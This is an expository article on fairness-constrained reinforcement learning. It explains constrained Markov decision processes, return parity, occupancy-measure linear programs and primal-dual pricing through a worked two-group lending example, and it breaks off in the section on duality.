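# Fairness-constrained reinforcement learning and constrained Markov decision processes

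## Sequential decisions and the fairness criteria carried into them

Fairness-constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for systems that repeatedly make decisions about people and must keep differences in how those people fare within some limit. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the results of its actions how to earn the most reward over time. The fairness limit is usually a constraint, so the program maximises its reward only among the ways of acting that respect the limit. The standard mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker maximises one long-run total while keeping others within bounds.

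Most work on fairness in machine learning concerns single predictions, such as when a model trained on past records classifies a new loan applicant as likely to repay or not. But over a few years, a real lender comes to judge people whose finances it has helped shape. An applicant it refuses may turn to more expensive credit and return a year later in worse financial shape, while a borrower who repays returns with a better record. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) presents a small model of this situation, and its lender will serve as the example throughout.

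### A lender as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated decisions. At each step the decision-maker observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $R(s,a)$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018) point out in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, that this is a restriction on the state, which has to include everything about the past that matters for the future. For example, if old defaults affect repayment, the lender's state has to include them.

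In the lending model, each applicant has a true probability of repaying, which the bank cannot see. The state is a pair of numbers $(\alpha, \beta)$ representing the bank's belief about that probability. One can read $\alpha$ as a count of good marks and $\beta$ as a count of bad ones, so the estimated chance of repayment is $q = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The bank can offer a loan ($a=1$) or refuse it ($a=0$). A repaid loan adds one to $\alpha$, and a default adds one to $\beta$. Wen and colleagues also let a refusal add some amount $\tau \ge 0$ to $\beta$, to represent the harm it does to the applicant's ability to repay later. This addition is not a statistical update, since the bank learns nothing from a refusal.

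The bank's reward is its profit. The bank gains interest $I$ when the borrower repays and loses the principal, set here to 1, when the borrower defaults. (The original model also subtracts a penalty for risk, which this example omits.) The expected profit on a loan is $qI - (1-q)$, and the bank earns zero if it refuses the loan.

As an invented example, let $I = 0.3$ and $\tau = 1$, and take an applicant at $(3,1)$. The estimated chance of repayment is 0.75, just below the break-even point of 0.77, so a loan loses 0.025 on average. A bank that looks only one step ahead refuses. The refusal moves the applicant to $(3,2)$, where the estimate is 0.60, so the bank has a stronger reason to refuse next time. If the bank had lent, the applicant would have had a 75% chance of moving to $(4,1)$, where the estimate is 0.80 and a loan earns 0.04 on average.

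To say which choice is better overall we need a few more terms. A policy $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The return of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards over time,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a profit ten rounds away has about 35% of the weight of a profit now. At $\gamma = 0$ the bank cares only about the present round.

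The action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. It satisfies a recursive equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

In every state, an unconstrained decision-maker does best by taking an action with the highest $Q^*$. Suppose the applicant is at $(3,1)$, there are only two rounds, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Lending is worth $-0.025 + 0.9 \times 0.75 \times 0.04 = 0.002$. Refusing is worth zero, because the bank would refuse again in the second round. Lending is therefore slightly better, even though it loses money in the first round. A longer horizon can only add to the value of lending, since the bank can always refuse later.

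This calculation assumed that the bank knows $P$ and $R$. That makes the problem one of planning, because the bank can compute $Q^*$ from the equation without making any loans. If the bank does not know $P$ and $R$, it faces a learning problem and has to estimate the values from experience. This requires exploration, which means sometimes taking an action whose value is uncertain to learn more about it. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) notes that classical optimisation methods need a complete description of the environment, which is often missing in practice.

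Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that a bank cannot know whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and that it may have the least data about people whom lenders have excluded in the past. The direct way to find out is to explore, by lending to some applicants it would otherwise refuse. But exploration makes decisions partly random, so two applicants with the same features may get different answers, and Lee and colleagues warn that this could breach non-discrimination law in some settings.

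### The lender's profit and the applicant's benefit

Nothing so far measures how the applicants fare. Wen and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, $\rho(s,a)$, for the benefit to the individual, and keep it apart from $R$. In their loan model $\rho = 1$ when the bank offers a loan and 0 when it refuses. The bank goes on maximising profit, and the fairness constraint applies to $\rho$. For a group $z$, the group return is the expected cumulative benefit to its members:

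$$J_z(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \rho(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, \text{group } z\Big].$$

The choice of $\rho$ matters a good deal morally. If every loan counts as a benefit, so does a loan that ends in default, even though it leaves the borrower with a worse record. A designer could instead count only repaid loans, or the change in borrowers' creditworthiness. These definitions can rank the same two policies in opposite orders, and the mathematics of constraints provides no basis for choosing among them.

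### Three criteria for a single decision

The fairness criteria used for sequential decisions come mostly from work on one-shot classification. In a lending example, $A$ is the applicant's group, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the lender offers a loan, and $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay it.

Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in both groups:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1).$$

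Demographic parity is easy to check because it needs no information about who repays. Ignoring repayment is also its weakness, since a bank could choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still satisfy it, as long as it approved the same percentage of each.

Equality of opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as an alternative, requires the same acceptance rate among the people who would repay:

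$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1).$$

A perfect predictor always satisfies this condition. But checking it requires data on $Y$, which a lender sees only for the people it accepted.

Individual fairness drops the groups and compares persons. In the version of Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, similar people must get similar treatment:

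$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the probability distribution over outcomes for person $x$, $D$ measures the distance between two such distributions, and $d$ measures how much two people differ in ways relevant to the decision. For a yes-or-no loan and the usual choice of $D$, the chances of acceptance for two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by at most ten percentage points. Somebody has to supply $d$, and Dwork and colleagues imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it.

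Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, avoid the need for an outside measure by letting expected reward play that part. Their criterion, meritocratic fairness, is that the lender may give applicant $j$ a higher chance than applicant $k$ only if $j$ is the better prospect:

$$\pi_j > \pi_k \ \text{ only if } \ f_j(x_j) > f_k(x_k),$$

where $f_j(x_j)$ is the expected payoff from choosing $j$, given that person's application $x_j$. The difficulty is that the lender does not know $f$ at the start and has to learn it.

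These criteria can conflict. Suppose that 100 people apply from each of two groups, that 80 in group 0 and 50 in group 1 would repay, and that the lender knows who they are. Lending to those 130 people satisfies equality of opportunity and meritocratic fairness, but the acceptance rates are 80% and 50%, so demographic parity fails. Equalising the rates at 65% would satisfy demographic parity, but the lender would have to turn away 15 people in group 0 who would repay and lend to 15 in group 1 who would not, which violates the other two criteria.

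Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that no score can meet three fairness conditions at once unless prediction is perfect or the groups repay at equal rates. The first condition is that the score is calibrated in each group, so that about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay. The second is that people who repay have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who default also have the same average score in both groups.

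### What the criterion applies to when decisions repeat

Surveys of the field mostly sort methods by their notion of fairness. Gajane and colleagues divide the work on single decision-makers into individual fairness, group fairness, guaranteed minimum selection rates and other notions, and they treat long-term fairness separately. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, give a finer list that includes definitions based on social welfare functions and on $Q$-values. They find that the definitions are highly inconsistent and that some are mutually exclusive.

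When decisions repeat, a designer working from any of these lists must also decide whether fairness is a property of each decision, of the total over time, of the population's final condition, or of the learning process.

The most direct way to carry a fairness criterion into a sequential problem is to apply it to each decision. A bank, for example, would match its acceptance rates across groups in every round. This protects current applicants and is simple to audit, but it ignores how loans and refusals affect people later, and it can leave a group worse off than having no rule.

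A requirement on the total lets the rounds offset one another. The usual form is return parity, which holds when the group returns differ by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$|J_0(\pi) - J_1(\pi)| \le \epsilon.$$

The name "return parity" comes from *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which compares the groups' expected discounted rewards. Wen and colleagues state the condition in terms of $\rho$ and call it demographic parity, although it differs from the one-shot criterion of that name. Suppose that a bank accepts 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 this year, and the reverse next year. Neither year satisfies one-shot demographic parity, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the two-year returns are 0.96 for group 0 and 0.94 for group 1, which satisfies return parity with a tolerance of 0.05. Whether that is fair seems to depend on whether the same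 people apply in both years, because next year's loans don't make up for this year's refusals if they go to different members of group 1.

Groups with equal returns can still end up far apart in creditworthiness. Two groups might both start at $(3,1)$ and receive a loan every year for ten years, with true repayment probabilities of 0.9 in the first group and 0.6 in the second. Their returns are identical, but after ten years the average estimated chance of repayment is $12/14 \approx 0.86$ in the first group and $9/14 \approx 0.64$ in the second. A designer who cares about that gap has to constrain the state of the population, for example by limiting the difference in average creditworthiness at some final date. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) likewise approaches long-term fairness through the effect of decisions on people's qualifications, and its analysis suggests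 that short-term and long-term aims do not always conflict.

Return parity and limits on the final state usually describe the policy that the bank ends up with. They may be silent about the applicants it dealt with while it was still learning. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, object that learning can be long or even continual, and that to forgive unfairness during it may badly mistreat the people on whom the system learns. They therefore extend meritocratic fairness to every decision the learner makes. With high probability, in every round and every state,

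$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \ \Rightarrow\ \mathcal{L}(s,a,h) \ge \mathcal{L}(s,a',h),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(s,a,h)$ is the probability with which the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ after the history $h$.

Jabbari and colleagues define merit by $Q^*$ because a definition based on immediate reward would prohibit any short-term sacrifice. For example, a loan to the applicant at $(3,1)$ loses 0.025 today, so a one-step rule would forbid the bank to favour lending over refusing. Under $Q^*$, lending is the better action, so the bank may not favour refusing. Merit still means value to the lender, however. The definition does not include $\rho$, and it does not protect an applicant whom a loan would greatly help at a small long-run loss to the bank.

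## Writing group fairness as a constraint on the policy

Return parity compares two totals, each of which depends on every decision the bank makes. A bank that wants the most profitable policy within a given tolerance therefore has to choose all its decisions together. When the bank knows how its population behaves, a linear program can often solve this problem exactly.

### A lender with two rounds

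In an invented example small enough to solve by hand, a bank serves two groups of equal size, A and B, and everyone applies for a loan in each of two rounds. Applicants are either strong or weak, and the bank can tell which. At the start, 80% of group A and 40% of group B are strong. The bank earns 1 on a loan to a strong applicant and loses 1 on a loan to a weak one. A weak applicant who gets a loan in round 1 becomes strong with probability 0.5 before round 2, and everyone else stays as they are. There is no discounting, and the benefit $\rho$ to an applicant is 1 for each loan.

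With no fairness constraint, the bank lends only to strong applicants. A loan to a weak applicant in round 1 loses 1 and brings a 50% chance of a loan that earns 1 in round 2, so its expected value is $-1 + 0.5 \times 1 = -0.5$. A loan to a weak applicant in round 2 loses 1 and has no later benefit.

Over the two rounds, the bank earns $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$ per member of group A and $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ per member of group B, which averages to 1.2 per applicant. Each loan earns 1 under this policy, so the numbers of loans per member are also 1.6 and 0.8. The bank satisfies equality of opportunity in both rounds because every strong applicant gets a loan, but the group returns differ by 0.8.

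### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more further quantities that the decision-maker must keep within limits. Each of these has a cost function $c_i(s,a)$ and a limit $d_i$. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,m.$$

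*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits the constrained MDP framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book. The survey describes the framework's use in safety, where the reward might measure how fast a vehicle completes its route and the cost might measure risk.

The limits apply to expected totals, so a policy can exceed a limit on some runs as long as it stays within it on average. In lending, a constraint on the average member of group B guarantees nothing to any particular member, and the bank may still refuse that person in both rounds.

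### Occupancy measures

Searching directly over policies is awkward because returns are not linear in the policy. Suppose the bank lends to weak applicants in group B with probability $p$ in round 1 and $q$ in round 2. The share of group B that is still weak in round 2 is $0.6(1-0.5p)$, so the bank makes $0.6(1-0.5p)q$ loans to weak applicants per member of group B in that round. This expression contains the product $pq$, and more rounds would introduce products of more probabilities.

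The occupancy measure removes the products. It counts how often, in expectation, a policy leads to each pair of a state and an action, with later visits discounted:

$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

Every return is a weighted sum of these counts. The bank's profit is $\sum_{s,a} x(s,a) R(s,a)$, and replacing $R$ with any cost or benefit gives its total.

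Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, because the visits have to agree with the dynamics. If $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in state $s'$, then for every $s'$

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a).$$

The left side is the discounted number of visits to $s'$. The right side adds the visits from starting in $s'$ to the discounted visits from transitions into $s'$ from the previous step. These equations are called the flow constraints.

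The flow constraints are also sufficient. Take any non-negative $x$ that satisfies them and define a policy by normalising within each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}.$$

Under this policy, the visit totals $m(s) = \sum_a x(s,a)$ satisfy $m(s') = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_s P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, m(s)$, where $P_\pi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ when the bank follows $\pi$. For $\gamma < 1$, the only solution to this system is the true visit counts under $\pi$. So $x$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi$, and optimising over occupancy measures is equivalent to optimising over policies. If a state has no visits, the denominator is zero, and the bank can choose any action there without changing any return.

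Many authors multiply $x$ by $1-\gamma$ so that its entries sum to 1. This rescales all returns equally and leaves the best policy unchanged, but it changes what a tolerance means. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a tolerance of 0.05 on the rescaled returns allows a difference of 0.5 in the discounted totals.

### The fair linear program

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, the later version of *Fairness with Dynamics*, use occupancy measures to find the best policy under return parity. They split the state into the group $z$ and everything else, $\tilde{s}$. If $p_z$ is the share of the population in group $z$, the group return is

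$$J_z = \frac{1}{p_z} \sum_{\tilde{s},a} x((z,\tilde{s}),a)\, \rho((z,\tilde{s}),a).$$

The problem is then

$$\begin{aligned} \max_{x \ge 0} \quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) R(s,a) \\ \text{subject to} \quad & \text{the flow constraint for every state}, \\ & -\epsilon \le J_0 - J_1 \le \epsilon. \end{aligned}$$

The objective and constraints are linear in $x$, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve in time polynomial in its size. Wen and colleagues prove that its solution gives the best fair policy whenever a fair policy exists. Dropping one side of the last line gives a one-sided version, which lets the bank favour the disadvantaged group by any amount.

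The two-round lender has a separate occupancy measure for each round, and three numbers describe the policies worth considering. Let $u$ be the share of group B that is weak and gets a loan in round 1, and $v$ the share that is weak and gets a loan in round 2. Let $w$ be the number of loans per head that the bank withholds from strong applicants in group A. We can ignore policies that refuse strong applicants in B or lend to weak ones in A, because both would lose money and widen the gap.

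A first-round loan to a weak applicant leads to half a loan, on average, in round 2, because that is the applicant's chance of becoming strong. The loans per head are therefore

$$\text{A: } 1.6 - w, \qquad \text{B: } 0.8 + 1.5u + v,$$

and the profits per head are

$$\text{A: } 1.6 - w, \qquad \text{B: } 0.8 - 0.5u - v.$$

A gap of at most 0.2 requires $1.5u + v + w \ge 0.6$. Narrowing the gap by one loan per head costs $0.5/1.5 = 1/3$ through first-round loans to weak applicants in B, and 1 through either second-round loans to them or refusals in A. The bank should therefore narrow the gap only through first-round loans, with $u = 0.4$ and $v = w = 0$. Lagrange multipliers extend this comparison of costs to problems too large to solve by inspection.

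The policy is recovered by normalising. In round 1, weak applicants make up 0.6 of group B, and those who get a loan make up 0.4 of the group, so the bank grants weak applicants' requests with probability $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$. Group B now gets $0.8 + 1.5 \times 0.4 = 1.4$ loans per head, 0.2 fewer than group A. The profit on group B falls to $0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$, and the average over both groups is $(1.6+0.6)/2 = 1.1$.

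The linear program requires listing every state, and there can be infinitely many. For example, when the bank's state is the pair of counts $(\alpha,\beta)$, both counts can grow without bound. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* covers this case with a program in countably many variables and methods for approximating it by finite programs.

### The best fair policy may have to randomise

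An unconstrained MDP always has an optimal policy that takes a single fixed action in each state. Wen and colleagues show that this can fail under return parity, as it does for the two-round lender. If the bank cannot randomise, its best option within the tolerance is to lend to every weak applicant in group B in round 1, which makes $u = 0.6$. Group B then gets 1.7 loans per head, compared with group A's 1.6, and the average profit is 1.05. The lottery earns 1.1 because the bank makes only as many unprofitable loans as the tolerance requires.

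Linear programming also limits how much randomising is necessary. A linear program that has an optimal solution has one at a corner of its feasible region, where the number of non-zero variables is at most the number of constraints apart from $x \ge 0$. Each state that the policy visits has one flow constraint and needs at least one non-zero variable, so each further constraint can add at most one more action in one of those states. With a single binding limit on the gap, the lender therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

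The bank can draw lots separately for each weak applicant in group B, or draw once for all of them together, lending to all with probability 2/3 and to none with probability 1/3. The expected number of loans per head is 1.4 in both cases. With separate draws and a large group, the actual gap between the groups will be close to 0.2, but with a single draw, group B ends up either 0.1 ahead of group A or 0.8 behind it.

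Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) face this difficulty in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* because their algorithms return a probability distribution over policies. The distribution satisfies the constraints on average, but a policy drawn from it may violate them badly. They therefore replace each constraint $g \le 0$ with $\max\{0, g\} \le 0$, so that slack under one policy cannot cancel a violation under another, which would rule out the single draw in the bank example.

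A policy that draws each decision at random can give different answers to applicants with identical records, as can exploration. Return parity allows this because it compares only group averages.

### A fair policy may not exist

Wen and colleagues also prove that in some MDPs no policy satisfies return parity at a given tolerance. This happens in the two-round lending example if the benefit is being strong in round 2 instead of receiving loans. Strong applicants never become weak, so at least 80% of group A will be strong in round 2. Even if the bank lends to every weak applicant in group B in round 1, only $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 70\%$ of group B will be strong. The gap is at least 0.1, so no policy can meet a tolerance of 0.05.

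A fair policy always exists when $\rho$ depends only on the action, as it does when every loan counts as 1. Wen and colleagues prove this by noting that if the bank ignores the state and grants every application with the same probability, both groups get the same expected number of loans. Lending to everyone and lending to no one are both such policies.

The result is weaker support for return parity than it may appear, because the policies that guarantee existence are often very unprofitable. If the two-round bank lends to everyone, it earns $0.8 - 0.2 + 0.9 - 0.1 = 1.4$ per member of group A and $0.4 - 0.6 + 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.2$ per member of group B. The average is 0.8, compared with 1.1 for the best policy within a tolerance of 0.2.

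### Fixed groups and different dynamics

The formula for $J_z$ in the linear program assumes what Wen and colleagues call separability, meaning that no action or event changes a person's group. Return parity concerns people who start in group $z$, while the occupancy measure records the group they belong to at each visit. If membership is constant, these groups are the same, so adding up the visits with label $z$ gives the right total.

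Wen and colleagues give race and gender as attributes that satisfy the assumption, and suggest that fairness properties may not make sense for attributes that change. This seems hasty, since a regulator could reasonably care about fairness across age bands or neighbourhoods. One solution is to add each person's starting group to the state. That label never changes, so the linear program applies again, but the resulting policy may treat two people differently because of where they lived years ago.

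Wen and colleagues instead use a search method for problems that lack separability or have continuous states. It samples many candidate policies and simulates each one. It favours those closest to satisfying the constraint until enough of them satisfy it, then favours the most rewarding. With enough simulated runs, a policy it returns is fair with high probability. The number of runs in their bound grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ requires about four times as many. The method may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal.

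Wen and colleagues' definition of separability also requires both groups to have the same transition probabilities. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023) drop this condition in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* and give each group its own transition function $P_z$. In their lending example, a refusal can lower the credit score of an applicant from the disadvantaged group but does not affect the score of an applicant from the other group. Their linear program has a separate occupancy measure for each group, with its own flow constraints, and the fairness constraints link the groups in pairs.

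Different dynamics can change the policy considerably. Suppose that weak applicants in group B become strong after a loan with probability 0.25 instead of 0.5. On average, each first-round loan to them now loses 0.75 and adds 1.25 loans in total. To stay within a gap of 0.2, the bank needs $u = 0.6/1.25 = 0.48$, so it must lend to them with probability 0.8. The average profit falls from 1.1 to 1.02. A bank that wrongly assumed the higher rate would keep the probability at 2/3 and have a gap of 0.3.

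For planning in a known environment, return parity can be written as two ordinary CMDP constraints, each of which limits a single return. If each loan to a member of group A has a cost of $1/p_A$ and each loan to a member of group B has a cost of $-1/p_B$, the expected total cost is $J_A - J_B$. One constraint limits this cost and the other limits its negative. The transition probabilities may depend on the group, because the group is part of the state. Wen and colleagues' linear program would also work unchanged with group-specific dynamics, since its derivation only requires group membership to stay constant. Satija and colleagues present the pairwise comparison of returns as the main difference from an ordinary CMDP. This comparison causes more trouble when the bank has to estimate both returns from data.

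*Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a different reduction to a CMDP. It gives each group its own policy and limits the gap between group returns on each of several tasks. If the policy for group $j$ stays fixed while the policy for group $i$ changes, then $J_j$ is a known number, and parity becomes a floor and a ceiling:

$$J_j - \epsilon \le J_i \le J_j + \epsilon.$$

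For the two-round bank, holding group A at 1.6 loans per person means group B must get between 1.4 and 1.8. Each update is then a standard constrained problem for a single group, but the result can depend on which group is updated first.

### Budgets, parity and parity in every round

Return parity limits a difference. A group budget instead sets an upper limit $d_z$ on the expected cumulative harm to each group, without reference to the others:

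$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, \text{group } z\Big] \le d_z \quad \text{for every group } z.$$

This is already in CMDP form, and under separability it adds one linear inequality per group to the linear program.

Suppose the harm is a refusal. The unconstrained bank refuses members of group A 0.4 times on average and members of group B 1.2 times. It therefore satisfies a budget of 1.2 refusals per person for each group, even though it refuses members of group B three times as often. Conversely, a bank that refuses everyone satisfies return parity exactly, with two refusals per person in both groups.

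A tighter budget can have the same effect as parity. If the bank may refuse members of group B at most 0.6 times per head, it must give them at least 1.4 loans per head. The most profitable way to do this is again to lend to weak applicants in round 1 with probability 2/3, which yields a profit of 1.1.

The two constraints lead to different policies when loans to weak applicants lose more money. Suppose each one loses 3 instead of 1. A first-round loan to a weak applicant then loses $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$ and closes the gap by 1.5 loans, which costs 1.67 per loan of gap closed. Refusing strong applicants in group A costs only 1 per loan of gap closed. Under return parity, the bank therefore cuts group A from 1.6 loans per head to 1.0 and leaves group B at 0.8, so group B gains nothing. The average profit is 0.9. Under the budget of 0.6 refusals for group B, the bank has to raise that group to 1.4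 loans per head, while group A keeps its 1.6, and the average profit is only 0.7.

Satija and colleagues warn about this kind of levelling down and advise against using their algorithms where levelling down would be unsuitable. They illustrate it with two groups of simulated agents that cross a grid to a goal. One group moves exactly as directed, while the other often slips off course. Under the fairness constraint, the reliable group takes longer routes so that both groups reach the goal in similar times.

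Budgets avoid that outcome, but someone has to choose the levels $d_z$ and which harm to count. If the harm is a default, for example, the bank can satisfy any budget by lending to nobody.

Eaton and colleagues study a lower limit on each group's reward, rather than the upper limit a budget sets, and allow the limit to differ by group. They also consider maximising the reward of the worst-off group. If some policy gives every group the same reward $v$, then a policy that maximises the minimum reward gives every group at least $v$. They claim that every group gets more than $v$, but a group can get exactly $v$.

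Eaton and colleagues define group reward differently from Wen and colleagues in two ways. They do not divide by the size of the group, so if every group has the same reward floor, a group of 1,000 people needs ten times as much reward per head as a group of 10,000 to meet it. They also credit the reward to whichever groups the current state belongs to, so group membership need not be fixed.

A stricter form of parity applies in every round. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, maximise the decision-maker's long-run reward subject to equal acceptance rates at each step $h$:

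$$\Pr(a_h = 1 \mid \text{group A}) = \Pr(a_h = 1 \mid \text{group B}) \quad \text{for every } h.$$

Their learning algorithm uses a tolerance that shrinks as data accumulate. Without discounting, a gap of at most $\delta$ in each of $H$ rounds implies a total gap of at most $H\delta$. A limit of 0.1 in each of the bank's two rounds therefore keeps the total gap to at most 0.2, but the reverse does not hold. For example, the bank's best policy under a total limit of 0.2 gives both groups 0.8 loans per head in round 1, then gives group A 0.8 and group B 0.6 in round 2.

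To keep the gap at or below 0.1 in each round, the bank has to give group B at least 0.7 loans per head in both:

$$0.4 + u \ge 0.7, \qquad 0.4 + 0.5u + v \ge 0.7.$$

The bank makes no more second-round loans to weak applicants than it has to, so $v = 0.3 - 0.5u$. The profit on group B is then $0.8 - 0.5u - (0.3 - 0.5u) = 0.5$, whatever the value of $u$. The average over both groups is $(1.6 + 0.5)/2 = 1.05$.

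| Constraint | Loans per head, A | Loans per head, B | Gap in round 1 | Gap in round 2 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.20 |
| Total gap at most 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.10 |
| Gap at most 0.1 in each round (with $u = 0.4$) | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.05 |

The last row shows one of several equally profitable policies. The bank can choose any $u$ from 0.3 to 0.5, which means lending to weak applicants in group B in round 1 with a probability between 1/2 and 5/6. Above that range, group B would be more than 0.1 ahead in round 1. Group B has reason to prefer a higher $u$, because its loans per head rise from 1.4 to 1.6 across the range. The bank could also close the remaining second-round gap by refusing strong applicants in group A, at the same cost. A designer who prefers one of these outcomes has to add a further condition.

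Equality of opportunity also has more than one sequential version. Deng and colleagues compare acceptance rates among people who are qualified at each step, while Wen and colleagues compare the total benefits of people who were qualified at the start. An applicant who becomes qualified only after the first loan counts in round 2 under Deng and colleagues' definition but never counts under Wen and colleagues'.

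### Limits on what the policy may depend on

The fair policies so far treat weak applicants in group B better than weak applicants in group A. The linear program allows this because the group is part of the state, but the law may prohibit a lender from doing it.

Suppose the bank must use the same probabilities for both groups and keep the total gap at or below 0.2. Its best policy is to lend to every weak applicant in round 1 and only to strong applicants in round 2. Group A gets $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ loans per head and group B gets $1 + 0.7 = 1.7$, both more than before. Profit per head is 1.5 for group A and 0.5 for group B, so the average is 1.0, compared with 1.1 when the bank may use different probabilities for the two groups.

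This restriction takes the problem outside linear programming. The bank has to grant weak applicants the same chance in each group, so in each round

$$\frac{x_A(\text{weak}, \text{loan})}{x_A(\text{weak})} = \frac{x_B(\text{weak}, \text{loan})}{x_B(\text{weak})},$$

where $x_A(\text{weak})$ is the share of group A that is weak. In round 1 the denominators are the known numbers 0.2 and 0.6, and the condition is linear. In round 2 they depend on the loans that the bank made in round 1. Multiplying out then gives products of unknowns.

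Deng and colleagues face the same difficulty for a different reason. Their policies may use a person's group, but the decision-maker sees only the person's features, not whether the person is qualified. For example, a bank that sees only credit scores has to give two applicants with the same score the same chance of a loan, even if only one is qualified. Requiring equality of opportunity at each step adds another ratio, because the number of qualified people in a later round depends on earlier decisions.

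The resulting programs have quadratic constraints, and no efficient method is known for solving such programs in general. Deng and colleagues solve relaxed versions with commercial optimisation software. They also assume that the training data show who was qualified, but a lender's own records would lack this information for the applicants it refused.

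## Solving the constrained problem by putting a price on unfairness

The fair linear program needs a variable for every state-action pair. A bank that describes each applicant by 20 features with ten possible values each has $10^{20}$ states, too many to list. Deep reinforcement learning avoids the list by using a neural network as the policy, but its standard algorithms maximise a single return and don't handle constraints. The usual remedy is to penalise the learner for exceeding the fairness limit and to adjust the penalty until the policy meets the limit.

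### The Lagrangian and the primal-dual loop

Take again the bank that lends to groups A and B over two rounds and must keep the gap in loans per head at or below $\epsilon = 0.2$. Let $g(\pi) = J_A(\pi) - J_B(\pi)$ be the gap under policy $\pi$. The Lagrangian is the profit minus a charge for the part of the gap above the limit:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(g(\pi) - \epsilon\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

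The number $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, or price. (A second multiplier would price a gap in favour of group B. It stays at zero in this example because group B never gets that far ahead.)

For a fixed price, maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary MDP with an altered reward. Since the groups are of equal size, each loan to a member of A carries a fee of $2\lambda$ and each loan to a member of B earns a subsidy of $2\lambda$. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can work with that reward. A primal-dual method then repeats three steps:

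1. Find the best policy $\pi_k$ at the current price $\lambda_k$, or at least improve the policy.
2. Measure the gap $g(\pi_k)$.
3. Set $\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(g(\pi_k) - \epsilon)\}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

The price goes up when the gap is above the limit and comes down when there is slack.

In the two-round example, a first-round loan to a weak applicant in B loses 0.5 on average and leads to 1.5 loans in total, each with a subsidy of $2\lambda$. The loan is worth making if $3\lambda > 0.5$, so the critical price is $1/6$. This is also the rate at which the bank's profit rises as the limit is relaxed. If a regulator relaxed the limit from 0.2 to 0.3, the bank's average profit would rise by $0.1 \times 1/6 \approx 0.017$ per applicant.

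### When pricing gives the right answer

Let $d(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian at price $\lambda$. A policy within the limit pays no charge, so $d(\lambda)$ is never below the best fair profit. The dual problem is to find the price that makes this upper bound as low as possible, and the duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best fair profit. For the two-round bank,

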